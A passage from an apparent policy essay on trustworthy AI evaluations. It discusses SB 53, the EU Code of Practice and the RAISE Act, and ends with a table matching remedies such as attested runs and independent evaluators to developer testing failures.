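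Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Without this rule, a perfect audit of the March model could remain on the company's website while customers used the May model, a problem that none of the standards solves alone. Continuous checks cost more than a single report, so they suggest automating checks on parts of the system that change quickly and using people only for what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions.

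### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January, bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. Its exception for good-faith statements applies only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". If the fictional developer wrote that it had run the test once, it would have to persuade a court that it was reasonable to regard the other five runs as debugging. If it didn't mention the number of runs, the court would have to decide whether the omission was misleading.

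SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they have to publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and the reason, as far as security and secrecy allow. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could recover the missing evidence later, but an ordinary reader still couldn't judge it.

European rules deal more directly with weak testing. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks and, as Carro and colleagues note, draw on independent sources of information when designing them. They must also elicit the model's capabilities in a way that minimizes the risk of underrating it and matches what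 realistic attackers could do. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar in safety to one that has already passed assessment or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search.

The commitment on elicitation addresses a gap that signatures and registers cannot close. It will be hard to enforce, because experts can disagree about what counts as state of the art. Evidence that a model's score was still rising when the testers stopped would help the AI Office argue that a developer had done too little elicitation.

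New York's RAISE Act is due to require large developers, from 1 January 2027, to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Incident reports could reveal dangers that tests had missed, but only after something had gone wrong. Neither American law nor the European Code requires developers to register every evaluation run or to have their models tested on questions drawn after the model is final.

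### Matching remedies to failures

In the table, "yes" means a remedy would prevent or expose the failure if those responsible applied it properly. "Partly" means it would help but leave an obvious way to evade it. The column for fresh questions assumes the developer commits to the model first and then proves which model answered.

| Failure | Signature | Attested run | Registered plan and runs | Fresh questions | Independent evaluator | Reporting standard |
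|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the result | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| The developer tests a different model | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The developer leaves out bad runs | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The developer changes the analysis after seeing the results | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| The developer trains the model on the test | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
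| The test measures the wrong thing | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| The testers make too little effort | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| The scorer makes mistakes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the score | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| The company restricts what evaluators see or publish | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
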